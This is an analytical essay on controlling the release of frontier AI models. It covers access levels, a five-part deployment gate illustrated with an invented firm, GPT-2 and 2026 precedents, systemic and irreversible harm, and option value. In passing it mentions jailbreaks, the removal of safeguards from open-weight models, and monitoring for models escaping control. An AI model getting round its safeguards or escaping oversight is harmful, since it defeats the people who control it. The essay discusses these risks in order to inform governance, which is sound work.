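# Controlling the Release of Frontier AI Models to Prevent Systemic and Irreversible Harm

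## What it means to gate a release, and the argument for doing so

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a contract, whereas earlier AI systems did one job each. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else can use it only if someone who can run it gives them access.

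Deployment means making a model available for use, whether inside the developer, to selected outsiders or to everyone. Developers have mostly decided for themselves when and how to deploy their models. But some researchers, officials and company staff hold that before the most powerful models reach the public, someone should decide whether society can bear the consequences, and should have the power to refuse the release. They are concerned about systemic and irreversible harm. Systemic harm spreads through connections or dependencies that many people and institutions share, so the total is greater than the sum of separate accidents. Irreversible harm is harm that society could not realistically undo afterwards.

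Much work on AI safety is model-level, meaning it aims to make a single model behave as its developer intends, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests and testing its outputs. The case for controlling releases rests on broader, ecosystem-level reasoning, which means judging a release by how it would affect the world, including attackers, defenders, rival developers and public institutions.

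### How access widens

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale of seven. Four steps matter most for decisions about release. They differ in how much the developer can still do after giving people access, including how far it can adjust the safeguards (measures around or inside a model that block or detect dangerous use).

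| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still monitor | What it can still change | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Its own staff and systems | All use, if it keeps records | Everything, including the weights | The whole model, which it can delete |
| Staged access | Selected outsiders, then wider groups | Use by each approved account | The model, its safeguards and usage limits | One user's access or everyone's |
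| General release | Any customer or member of the public, through a service the developer runs | Use by each account, across far more accounts | The model, its safeguards and usage limits | One user's access or everyone's |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Almost nothing | Its own copy and later versions | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Even if a developer deploys a model only internally, someone could steal the weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

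Staged access gives the developer time to learn from a limited group. In June 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Between stages, the developer can watch what malicious actors do and study possible harms. Solaiman estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. But access can spread beyond the approved group, because a developer cannot fully monitor whether users share a screen or a password. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

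In a general release, the weights stay with the developer, and customers send requests and receive answers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the operator can still monitor, throttle or revoke use, and can patch or retire the model. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reports that Anthropic used the last of these controls in June 2026. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut both off for everyone, saying it could not reliably comply. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model quickly, though sometimes only by cutting off every user, but it cannot take back what users have already got out of the model, such as a working attack program.

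An open-weight release ends most of this control. People who download the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, merge it with other models and upload the result for others to alter again. Sites that host models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find another copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before such a release matters more, because the later interventions are no longer available. Developers also don't have to take the steps in order, and can publish the weights on the day they announce the model.

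Wider access also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people with little money can adapt the model to a language that has few other tools. Solaiman also raises a political problem with closed release, which lets a few rich companies decide who may use a powerful technology and for what.

### The five parts of a gate

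A deployment gate is a decision point that a model must pass before access to it widens. A decider applies a stated test and has the power to refuse. A full description of a gate specifies what triggers it, what evidence it requires, who decides, what happens if nobody decides, and what the decider can order.

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield has trained a model, Wren, that is good at finding security flaws in software. For two months, forty hospitals, banks and software firms have used Wren to search their own systems. Larkfield now wants to sell access to anyone with a credit card.

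In this case, the trigger is a score above a fixed mark on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the rule applies each time access widens. A rule could instead use the amount of computing power that went into training, which is easy to measure early but only loosely related to danger. The developer's stated purpose for the model is a poor trigger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a scheme that places a system sold for education in a strict tier if its capability or autonomy calls for it.

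Under the rule, Larkfield must then produce outside testers' results on Wren, both with its safeguards running and after the testers have tried to get round them. It must also provide the past two months' usage records and show how many of the flaws that the forty users found have since been repaired. The number of repairs depends on work done outside Wren, so making the model better behaved would not change it. If Larkfield wanted to publish the weights, the test would have to be harder, because the safeguards would need to survive retraining by an attacker.

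A panel of five people decides whether Larkfield can release the model. A public regulator appoints them, and none of them works for Larkfield or a competitor. Larkfield's own safety committee could decide instead, and would know the model better, but it would answer to people who earn money when the model is released.

The panel has 45 days to decide. If it doesn't, Wren stays limited to its forty users. If missing the deadline meant approval instead, an overworked panel would let through anything it had no time to read.

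Finally, the panel can approve the release, approve it with conditions such as identity checks for customers, prolong staged access, refuse, or send Wren back to internal use. If it learns that owners have repaired only 60 per cent of the flaws, it might refuse for now, tell Larkfield to admit two hundred more operators of critical systems, and set a new hearing in 90 days. Such a refusal postpones the release but does not permanently rule it out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends much the same for open-weight models, with concrete, testable safety criteria and deferred release for models that do not meet them.

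In practice, arrangements for gating releases often leave some of the five questions unanswered. When the US government set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models in June 2026, the White House said little about how it would enforce the review or which models the review covered, according to The New Indian Express.

### Testing, recall and pacing

Governments already test models before release, but testing alone does not gate a release. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported in May that the three companies would share unreleased models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Department of Commerce that had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements, so every major US developer took part, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let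 US government test AI models* describes the evaluations as voluntary and the center as lacking permanent legal standing. A tester in that position may find something alarming and be unable to stop the release, or may not receive the model at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would not receive new models from either company.

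Recall takes place after release, as with Anthropic's shutdown in June. It suits harms that build up slowly enough for someone to notice and act, but it requires the developer to still host the model, so it doesn't work for open weights. It can also hurt those who rely on the service, such as a hospital that uses it for night-time triage.

Gating a release means controlling who may use a model that already exists. It differs from pacing, which means slowing or pausing the development of new models, and a company can do either without the other. One company could train at full speed and release nothing, which would widen the gap between its private models and the public ones. Another could train slowly and publish the weights of each model on the day it finished.

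Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 contains elements of both pacing and gating. The company delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But for models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, he called for blocking either training, which is a form of pacing, or deployment, which would require a gate.

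In a measure that falls between the two, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help research future ones, which restricts internal deployment in order to slow development (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report). The report also says Anthropic is pausing the general release of new advanced models, but notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months. The Associated Press account mentions only the training delay, so the reported pause in releases is less certain.

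### Two precedents, from 2019 and 2023

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could produce coherent paragraphs, was the first well-known trial of the idea. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the others because it feared people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

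*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of how it used the nine months. The company gave four research institutions access to the larger models to study, among other things, how well people detect machine-written text and how extremists might use it. It also monitored public forums, where it found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February and mostly without the skill to carry it out, but no evidence that anyone had done so. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Meanwhile, a university student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University had independently replicated the model. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to researchers, while the Brown group went ahead, partly to show that replication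 was feasible.

The quiet nine months are weak evidence, since they fit equally well with the view that the delay helped people prepare and the view that GPT-2 was never dangerous. The delay was also an incomplete gate, because OpenAI itself chose the trigger, gathered the evidence and made the decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors would not have to fear losing access over an unflattering finding. The developer would no longer have made that choice, but it would have kept the power to refuse a release.

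Four years after GPT-2, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for public rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined a model as "frontier" if it was highly capable and could have abilities that severely threaten public safety. They named three problems that set such models apart from other software.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how to interpret those results. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, they discovered that asking a model to reason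 step by step improved its answers.

The deployment safety problem, as the paper defined it, is the difficulty of keeping a model from causing harm once it is in use. Users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Whether an action does harm may also depend on facts that the developer never sees. For example, the same persuasive text can be used in a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

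The proliferation problem is that capabilities can spread quickly. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years.

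For the riskiest models, Anderljung and colleagues considered a government licence for wide deployment, comparable to the approval a new medicine needs. They also sketched how the assessed risk could settle the outcome:

- A model with no severe risk would face no extra restriction.
- If the assessment left notable uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months.
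- If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer would add measures such as identity checks on customers and limits on retraining the model.
- A model whose severe risks nobody could reduce with enough confidence would stay undeployed, and its developer should consider deleting it.

They thought a deployment licence might sometimes come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally first. They therefore raised the possibility of licensing development as well. They also feared that hasty rules would burden small firms, hold back research and entrench the largest companies.

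GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to pose the severe risks their paper described.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2026 developers began to hold finished models that they were unwilling to release to everyone. In April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered far ahead of other models in cybersecurity, to approved organisations, as Gold reported. By November, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly far more capable than the public ones. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a research version of Claude had helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The same month METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated from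 Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who consider some of these models too dangerous to release. The fears of some insiders are weaker evidence than a measurement. But without an outside gate, a company alone must decide what to do with a finished model.

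### The argument in six premises

The conclusion of the argument for gating is that some frontier models should not go into general or open-weight release until a person or body with the power to refuse has found that society can bear the consequences. Because this covers only some models, the premises don't have to hold for every chatbot, but they must all hold for at least one model that a developer might want to release.

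1. General availability of some models could cause systemic harm. This fails if the damage stays with individual victims, or if ordinary defences absorb it much as they absorb fraud and hacking already.

2. Some of that harm could not be reversed. This fails if societies nearly always recover at a price they can pay, in which case releasing a model and correcting mistakes afterwards would do.

3. Good model behaviour does not suffice to prevent the harm. This fails if training, refusals and monitoring stop enough dangerous use even when millions of people have access.

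4. Holding a model back buys useful time, even when others can build or copy it. This fails if an equivalent model reaches attackers almost at once, or if defenders do nothing with the delay.

5. A decider can tell dangerous releases from safe ones with tolerable error. This fails if tests miss the dangerous models, or if they block so many harmless ones that the losses outweigh the protection.

6. Someone can be trusted with the power to refuse. This fails if every available decider lacks the necessary knowledge or would bend the decision towards its own commercial or political interests.

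## Systemic harm: how damage spreads beyond a single user

A harm can be very large without being systemic. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud 100,000 unconnected people. The total loss would be the same if the frauds were spread over ten years. The harm becomes systemic if the victims all use the same few banks, the banks freeze transfers while they investigate, and shops that weren't defrauded can't pay their suppliers. Showing that a harm is systemic therefore requires identifying what the victims share, how damage spreads through it, and why the damage is worse when it happens all at once.

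### What EU law and finance mean by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the act's definitions, limits the term to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

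The term has a narrower meaning in finance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the real economy and the internal market. The typical case is a cascade. Bank A fails and cannot repay bank B. Bank B quickly sells assets to raise cash, which pushes down their price. Bank C owns the same assets, so it also takes losses, even though it never lent to bank A.

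Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that systemic risk in finance starts inside the financial system, whereas the AI Act also covers harm that arises between a model and society, such as the erosion of democratic processes. Under the act, an AI harm can therefore count as systemic even if it involves no chain of failures.

AI could cause systemic harm in at least four ways, and controlling releases helps with some of them much more than others.

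### Many institutions relying on one model

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to sort emergency patients by urgency, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. The expected number of failures is one a month regardless of what the hospitals have in common, but the chance of many failures at once depends almost entirely on what they share.

| Arrangement | Months with at least one failure | Ten or more hospitals fail together | All 100 fail together |
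|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 63% | Once in 13 million months | Practically never |
| A tenth of each hospital's risk comes from one shared model | 60% | Once in 1,000 months | Once in 1,000 months |
| Five models that fail independently, each serving 20 hospitals | 5% | 5% of months | Once in 10 billion months |
| One model serves every hospital and fails as a whole | 1% | 1% of months | 1% of months |

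If all 100 hospitals fail at once, the harm is far more than 100 times that of a single failure, because no neighbouring hospital can take the patients. When all 100 rely on a single shared model, this happens about once every eight years. The other 99 months in 100 pass without any failure, so the arrangement looks safer most of the time than one in which hospitals fail independently. Even a small amount of sharing creates this danger. If only a tenth of the risk comes from a shared model, ten or more hospitals fail together about once every 83 years, instead of about once in a million years.

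According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one can reach every application that depends on it. Researchers call this shared dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do damage even when no system fails. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

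If two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the one that hires second gets the second name on the shared list. It would do better on average with an independent ranking of equal accuracy, because whenever the two rankings disagreed about the best candidate, it would get its own first choice, which is usually better than another list's second choice. A sufficiently accurate algorithm outweighs this disadvantage, so each firm prefers it whatever the other does. But a firm with an accurate ranking also leaves weaker candidates for its competitor. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm and yet make worse hires in total than if both had relied on people.

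The loss has a limit, however. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) studies a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when every firm chooses its best option given the others' choices, the hires are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof assumes that each source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If sources fall far enough short of that, the loss has no limit. The result is reassuring about ordinary inaccuracy, but it doesn't cover a shared model that goes badly wrong, which is what would threaten the hospitals.

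Institutions could avoid a monoculture by choosing different models, as in the third row of the table, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even after controlling for company and architecture. The comparison with random guessing may exaggerate the problem, because two unrelated models might both favour wrong answers that are closer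 to the truth.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Correlated errors don't always make everyone worse off, however. When applicants could choose between offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model. Firms made their best hires with the latest models, even though these shared more errors than a random selection.

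Later work also casts doubt on using a variety of models as a protection. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

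*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, notes that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. This protects them well against an outage, but much less against a mistake that both models make, because they may not notice a reason to switch.

Refusing one release would rarely prevent this kind of harm. When a panel examines a new model, nobody knows how many hospitals will adopt it, and if the panel refuses, they may all adopt an older model instead. The panel can block a model with a known serious defect, or require operators of critical services to keep a backup that fails under different conditions. Otherwise, it is up to hospitals and their regulators to limit how much hospitals depend on any one model.

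### More work than institutions can handle

Courts, regulators and software maintenance teams work at a human pace. A model that lets outsiders produce work for them much faster can overload them, even if they could easily handle each item alone. The harm begins abruptly, when the volume exceeds what they can process. For example, a bank that can test and install 20 critical software patches a month would keep up with 15, but if 40 arrived every month, it would have 120 known holes in its systems after half a year.

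In June, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning about the risk from frontier AI models. Software makers often have about 90 days to patch a flaw before its finder makes it public. This worked while discoveries were rare, but the board expects frontier models to find many more flaws. If too many critical patches arrive together, a bank must either leave itself exposed or test them less, and a badly tested patch can itself cause an outage. Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take experts days or weeks, but the board says a frontier model can now do it in minutes or hours.

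These pressures are systemic because almost all organisations use the same major operating systems and other common software. Many banks could have to install the same large batch of patches at the same time, and a successful attack on one could disrupt others through payments or a shared supplier. The warning is the board's judgement about a risk rather than a report of an actual crisis. The board accepts that frontier models will also strengthen defenders, but expects attackers to gain more in the short to medium term, because banks have to keep their services running and comply with regulations while they adapt.

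A gate suits this kind of harm well because the harm could arrive suddenly, comes from one identifiable capability, and depends in size on how many people get that capability before defenders are ready. Refusing general release can keep the number of attacks within what banks can handle while they increase their capacity. But the board expects malicious actors to obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, independent development or open access, so a refusal would only postpone the problem.

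The board also warned that giving frontier models only to certain kinds of institution, or only in selected countries, would help to fragment the EU's single market in finance. It noted that poorly equipped institutions can become the weakest link and affect the stability of the whole system. Giving access to too narrow a group of defenders could therefore itself create a systemic weakness.

### Agents that react to one another

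An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as placing orders or making payments, with little human involvement. When many agents interact, they can cause harm even if each one does what its owner wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

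Suppose a thousand trading agents each limit their owners' losses by selling a share if its price falls by 2%. One large sale pushes the price down by 2%. The agents sell, the price falls further, and other agents with a 5% limit start selling too. Each owner chose a sensible rule, but together the rules cause a crash. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recounts how trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value in the Flash Crash of 2010.

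Agents built on language models may be especially likely to act alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared the choices of people and language models in coordination games. Even when there was no reward for agreeing or disagreeing, the models' choices were much more alike than people's. Similar choices help when agents need to coordinate, such as on a common standard, but do harm when the agents all try to sell the same asset. Most of the evidence comes from games and simulations, and it is not yet known whether the same patterns arise elsewhere.

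Interactions between agents could also cause losses, which is a different problem from dependence on one provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of a JP Morgan Chase agent dealing with a Goldman Sachs agent, where a loss could occur even if neither bank's provider has failed.

Testing one model at a time could easily miss such a failure. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of how groups of models behave together, and a gate could require such an audit before release. For instance, testers could put a thousand copies of the new model into a simulated market alongside the models that traders already use. Refusing the release would help if the new model were the first that could cause a crash. If existing agents could already cause one, refusal would achieve little, and a rule that halts trading when prices fall too quickly would offer more protection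 because it applies to every agent in the market.

### The slow loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm that might have no single moment of failure. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so a government that treats its population badly risks losing revenue and cooperation.

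If AI systems do most of the work, society depends less on human labor. Each company has a good reason to replace staff with AI, since competitors that do so may undercut it. As people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in others. For example, companies that need few workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect workers. People could end up with little say over how their society runs even if no AI system seeks power or malfunctions.

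Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk involves a single event that causes a catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

Both papers offer arguments and scenarios, not measurements. One counterargument is that people could live well without being needed if they still owned the AI systems and kept the right to vote. That depends on whether courts, police and legislatures would keep enforcing those rights for people who had lost much of their bargaining power. There is little direct evidence either way because no society has been in that position.

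Gates are poorly suited to this problem. Suppose a panel refuses any model that would move more than 5% of the important decisions still in human hands to AI, and 50 successive models each move 2%. The panel approves all 50, and people lose 64% of the decisions they started with. Refusing any one of them would have delayed the outcome by a single release. The panel could count the running total, but it would then be refusing the latest model largely because of the models before it, and the company that made it could fairly ask why it should bear the whole burden.

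### Supervising the whole sector

Bank regulation had a similar gap before the 2008 financial crisis. Rules aimed at individual banks could make each one look sound while the same risks built up across many of them. Regulators later added macro-prudential rules, which deal with the system as a whole. For example, these rules can require banks to hold more capital while credit is growing quickly, and they set stricter requirements for banks whose failure would threaten the others. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a comparable approach for AI.

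In one of the proposal's two layers, companies, outside researchers and government testers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model is escaping control. A public coordinator passes each report to a group of specialists with a response plan ready. The coordinator also looks for patterns that no single company could see, such as the same type of jailbreak working on models from two or more companies, and tracks what the companies have in common, including data sources, cloud providers and software tools.

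The other layer requires stronger precautions for riskier systems. It starts from a score for how much damage a model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) multiplies the computing power used to train a model (C) by its autonomy (A) and its reach (R). Autonomy is measured relative to the most autonomous system in the sector and reach relative to the most widely deployed one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with A = 0.8 and R = 0.1, scores 8 × 10²⁴. If companies connect it to many more systems and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes five times as high, although the model itself is the same. A single decision before release could not account for that growth.

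Mehta combines this score with two others. One counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. An hour with full access to the model's internals might count five times as much as one through its ordinary interface, though Mehta describes the weights as placeholders. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A poor result could lead to tighter network isolation, more audits or a limit on how fast the company extends the model's use. Requirements would also rise across the sector when capabilities advanced quickly, and fall when progress slowed.

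None of this has been tested empirically, and the measurements needed to track connections between companies do not yet exist. Evaluators may not be able to score autonomy or reach consistently, and companies would have a reason to manipulate the results, just as banks have chosen favourable assumptions when estimating their own risks. Supervisors would also have much less time to react than financial supervisors do, since AI capabilities can change within weeks or months while credit cycles last years. Central banks can lend in an emergency if finance's safety buffers fail, but AI has no equivalent. Mehta recognises that borrowing the language of ratios and buffers could give false assurance, and plans to test the system through simulated incidents.

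The proposal covers only the systems that AI companies use internally. Mehta leaves public releases to a later phase, so the current version would not protect the 100 hospitals. If it were extended to public releases, the score for reach could help reveal the hospitals' dependence on one model. But none of the three scores measures how much influence people retain, so gradual disempowerment could continue while every score looked acceptable.

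### Is "systemic" too vague to justify a refusal?

Carey argues that the AI Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. The act also leaves providers to decide much of what the term means in practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) reports that, to identify models with systemic risk, the act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Neither threshold measures what those users have in common or how a failure would spread among them.

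Carey doesn't conclude that general-purpose AI should go unregulated. But the criticism becomes more serious if officials use the same concept to keep a product off the market. A company could lose a lot of money because officials considered its model a risk to "society as a whole", and might have no way to prove them wrong.

Supporters of gating can answer that financial regulators have also long worked with a loose definition. Under the 2010 regulation, every kind of financial firm and market may be systemically important to some degree. But the European Systemic Risk Board's job under that regulation is to monitor risks and issue warnings and recommendations. A broad term does less damage when the body using it cannot forbid anything, so the comparison supports using "systemic" to justify supervising models more than refusing their release.

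Expert opinion also varies with the kind of harm. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Depending on the risk, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before deployment would be effective, and 51% to 78% agreed that thresholds triggering an immediate halt to development or deployment would be. The survey assumed that the law would require the measures and that competent regulators would oversee them, so the results are opinions about how the measures would work in favourable conditions. Fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry.

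A better answer to Carey is that a panel can base a refusal on a specific account of the harm instead of on the word "systemic". In the invented example of Larkfield and its model Wren, the panel could state that hospitals across the country use the same patient-record software, that Wren can find serious security flaws in it, that the hospitals have repaired 60% of them, and that they can install 20 patches a month. Larkfield could challenge each of these claims, and it would know what had to change before the next hearing. Nobody can yet write a comparable statement about one model's contribution to gradual disempowerment, so a panel that refused a release on that ground alone would be open to Carey's criticism.

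## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The second premise of the case for gating is that some harms from frontier models cannot be reversed, whereas a bank that falls behind on security patches can catch up and a market can recover from a crash caused by its trading agents.

### Irreversible releases and irreversible harms

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and a licence gives the developer little control over what people do with their copies. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbade it. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it, and standard tests often miss the change.

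An irreversible release does not necessarily cause irreversible harm. OpenAI cannot recall GPT-2, but there is little reason to want it recalled. By July 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text, and *Beyond the Binary* reported no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by then. It also warned against treating this as proof of safety, because models are improving quickly.

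Irreversible harm can also follow a release the developer can reverse. Suppose an intruder uses a hosted model one afternoon to break into a hospital's network, copies the psychiatric notes of 50,000 patients, and disables equipment in intensive care. Two patients die. The developer closes the intruder's account that evening and withdraws the model the next day. This prevents further attacks, but it does not undo the deaths, and the intruder still has the notes.

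Lost institutions are harder to classify. If fraud destroys a town's only bank, another may open a few years later, but it will not have the same staff or the trust that customers built over decades. Whether the loss counts as irreversible depends on how long people are prepared to wait and what they would accept as a replacement. A panel that refuses a release because such a loss would be irreversible should therefore say what society would lose and why people could not rebuild it.

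Publishing weights can also turn a repairable harm into a lasting one. A city might afford to restore its computer systems after one attack, but not every month for years. A developer could cut the attackers off if they relied on a hosted model, but not if they had their own copy of the weights, so the city would have to find some other way to stop them.

Even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite the early internet as a case where initial design and governance decisions shaped what was possible long afterwards. They warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and potentially irreversible harms, but note that experts disagree about how likely this is.

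### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why postponing an irreversible decision can be worth a sacrifice. Their paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considers a government deciding whether to develop a piece of wilderness. If the government preserves the land now, it can still build later, but if it builds now, it cannot get the wilderness back, even if it later learns that the wilderness was worth more than it thought. The paper shows that the government should count losing the ability to choose later against building, even if it cares only about the average outcome.

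Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that people who plan as if the average outcome were certain choose irreversible options too often.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose general release brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a single loss of 100.

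- If the developer releases the model now, the benefits are 20 and the expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10. Releasing now is worth 10.
- The developer could instead give limited access for one period. This is worth only 2, but it is too narrow to cause the loss and it reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer then releases the model only if it is safe, which gives a 90% chance of a further 10. Waiting is worth 2 + 9 = 11.

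Now suppose the harm is reversible. If the model proves dangerous, the developer can withdraw it after one period and limit the loss to 20. The developer has a 90% chance of getting the full 20 in benefits, and a 10% chance of getting 10 in benefits and losing 20. Releasing now is therefore worth 18 − 1 = 17, which is much better than waiting.

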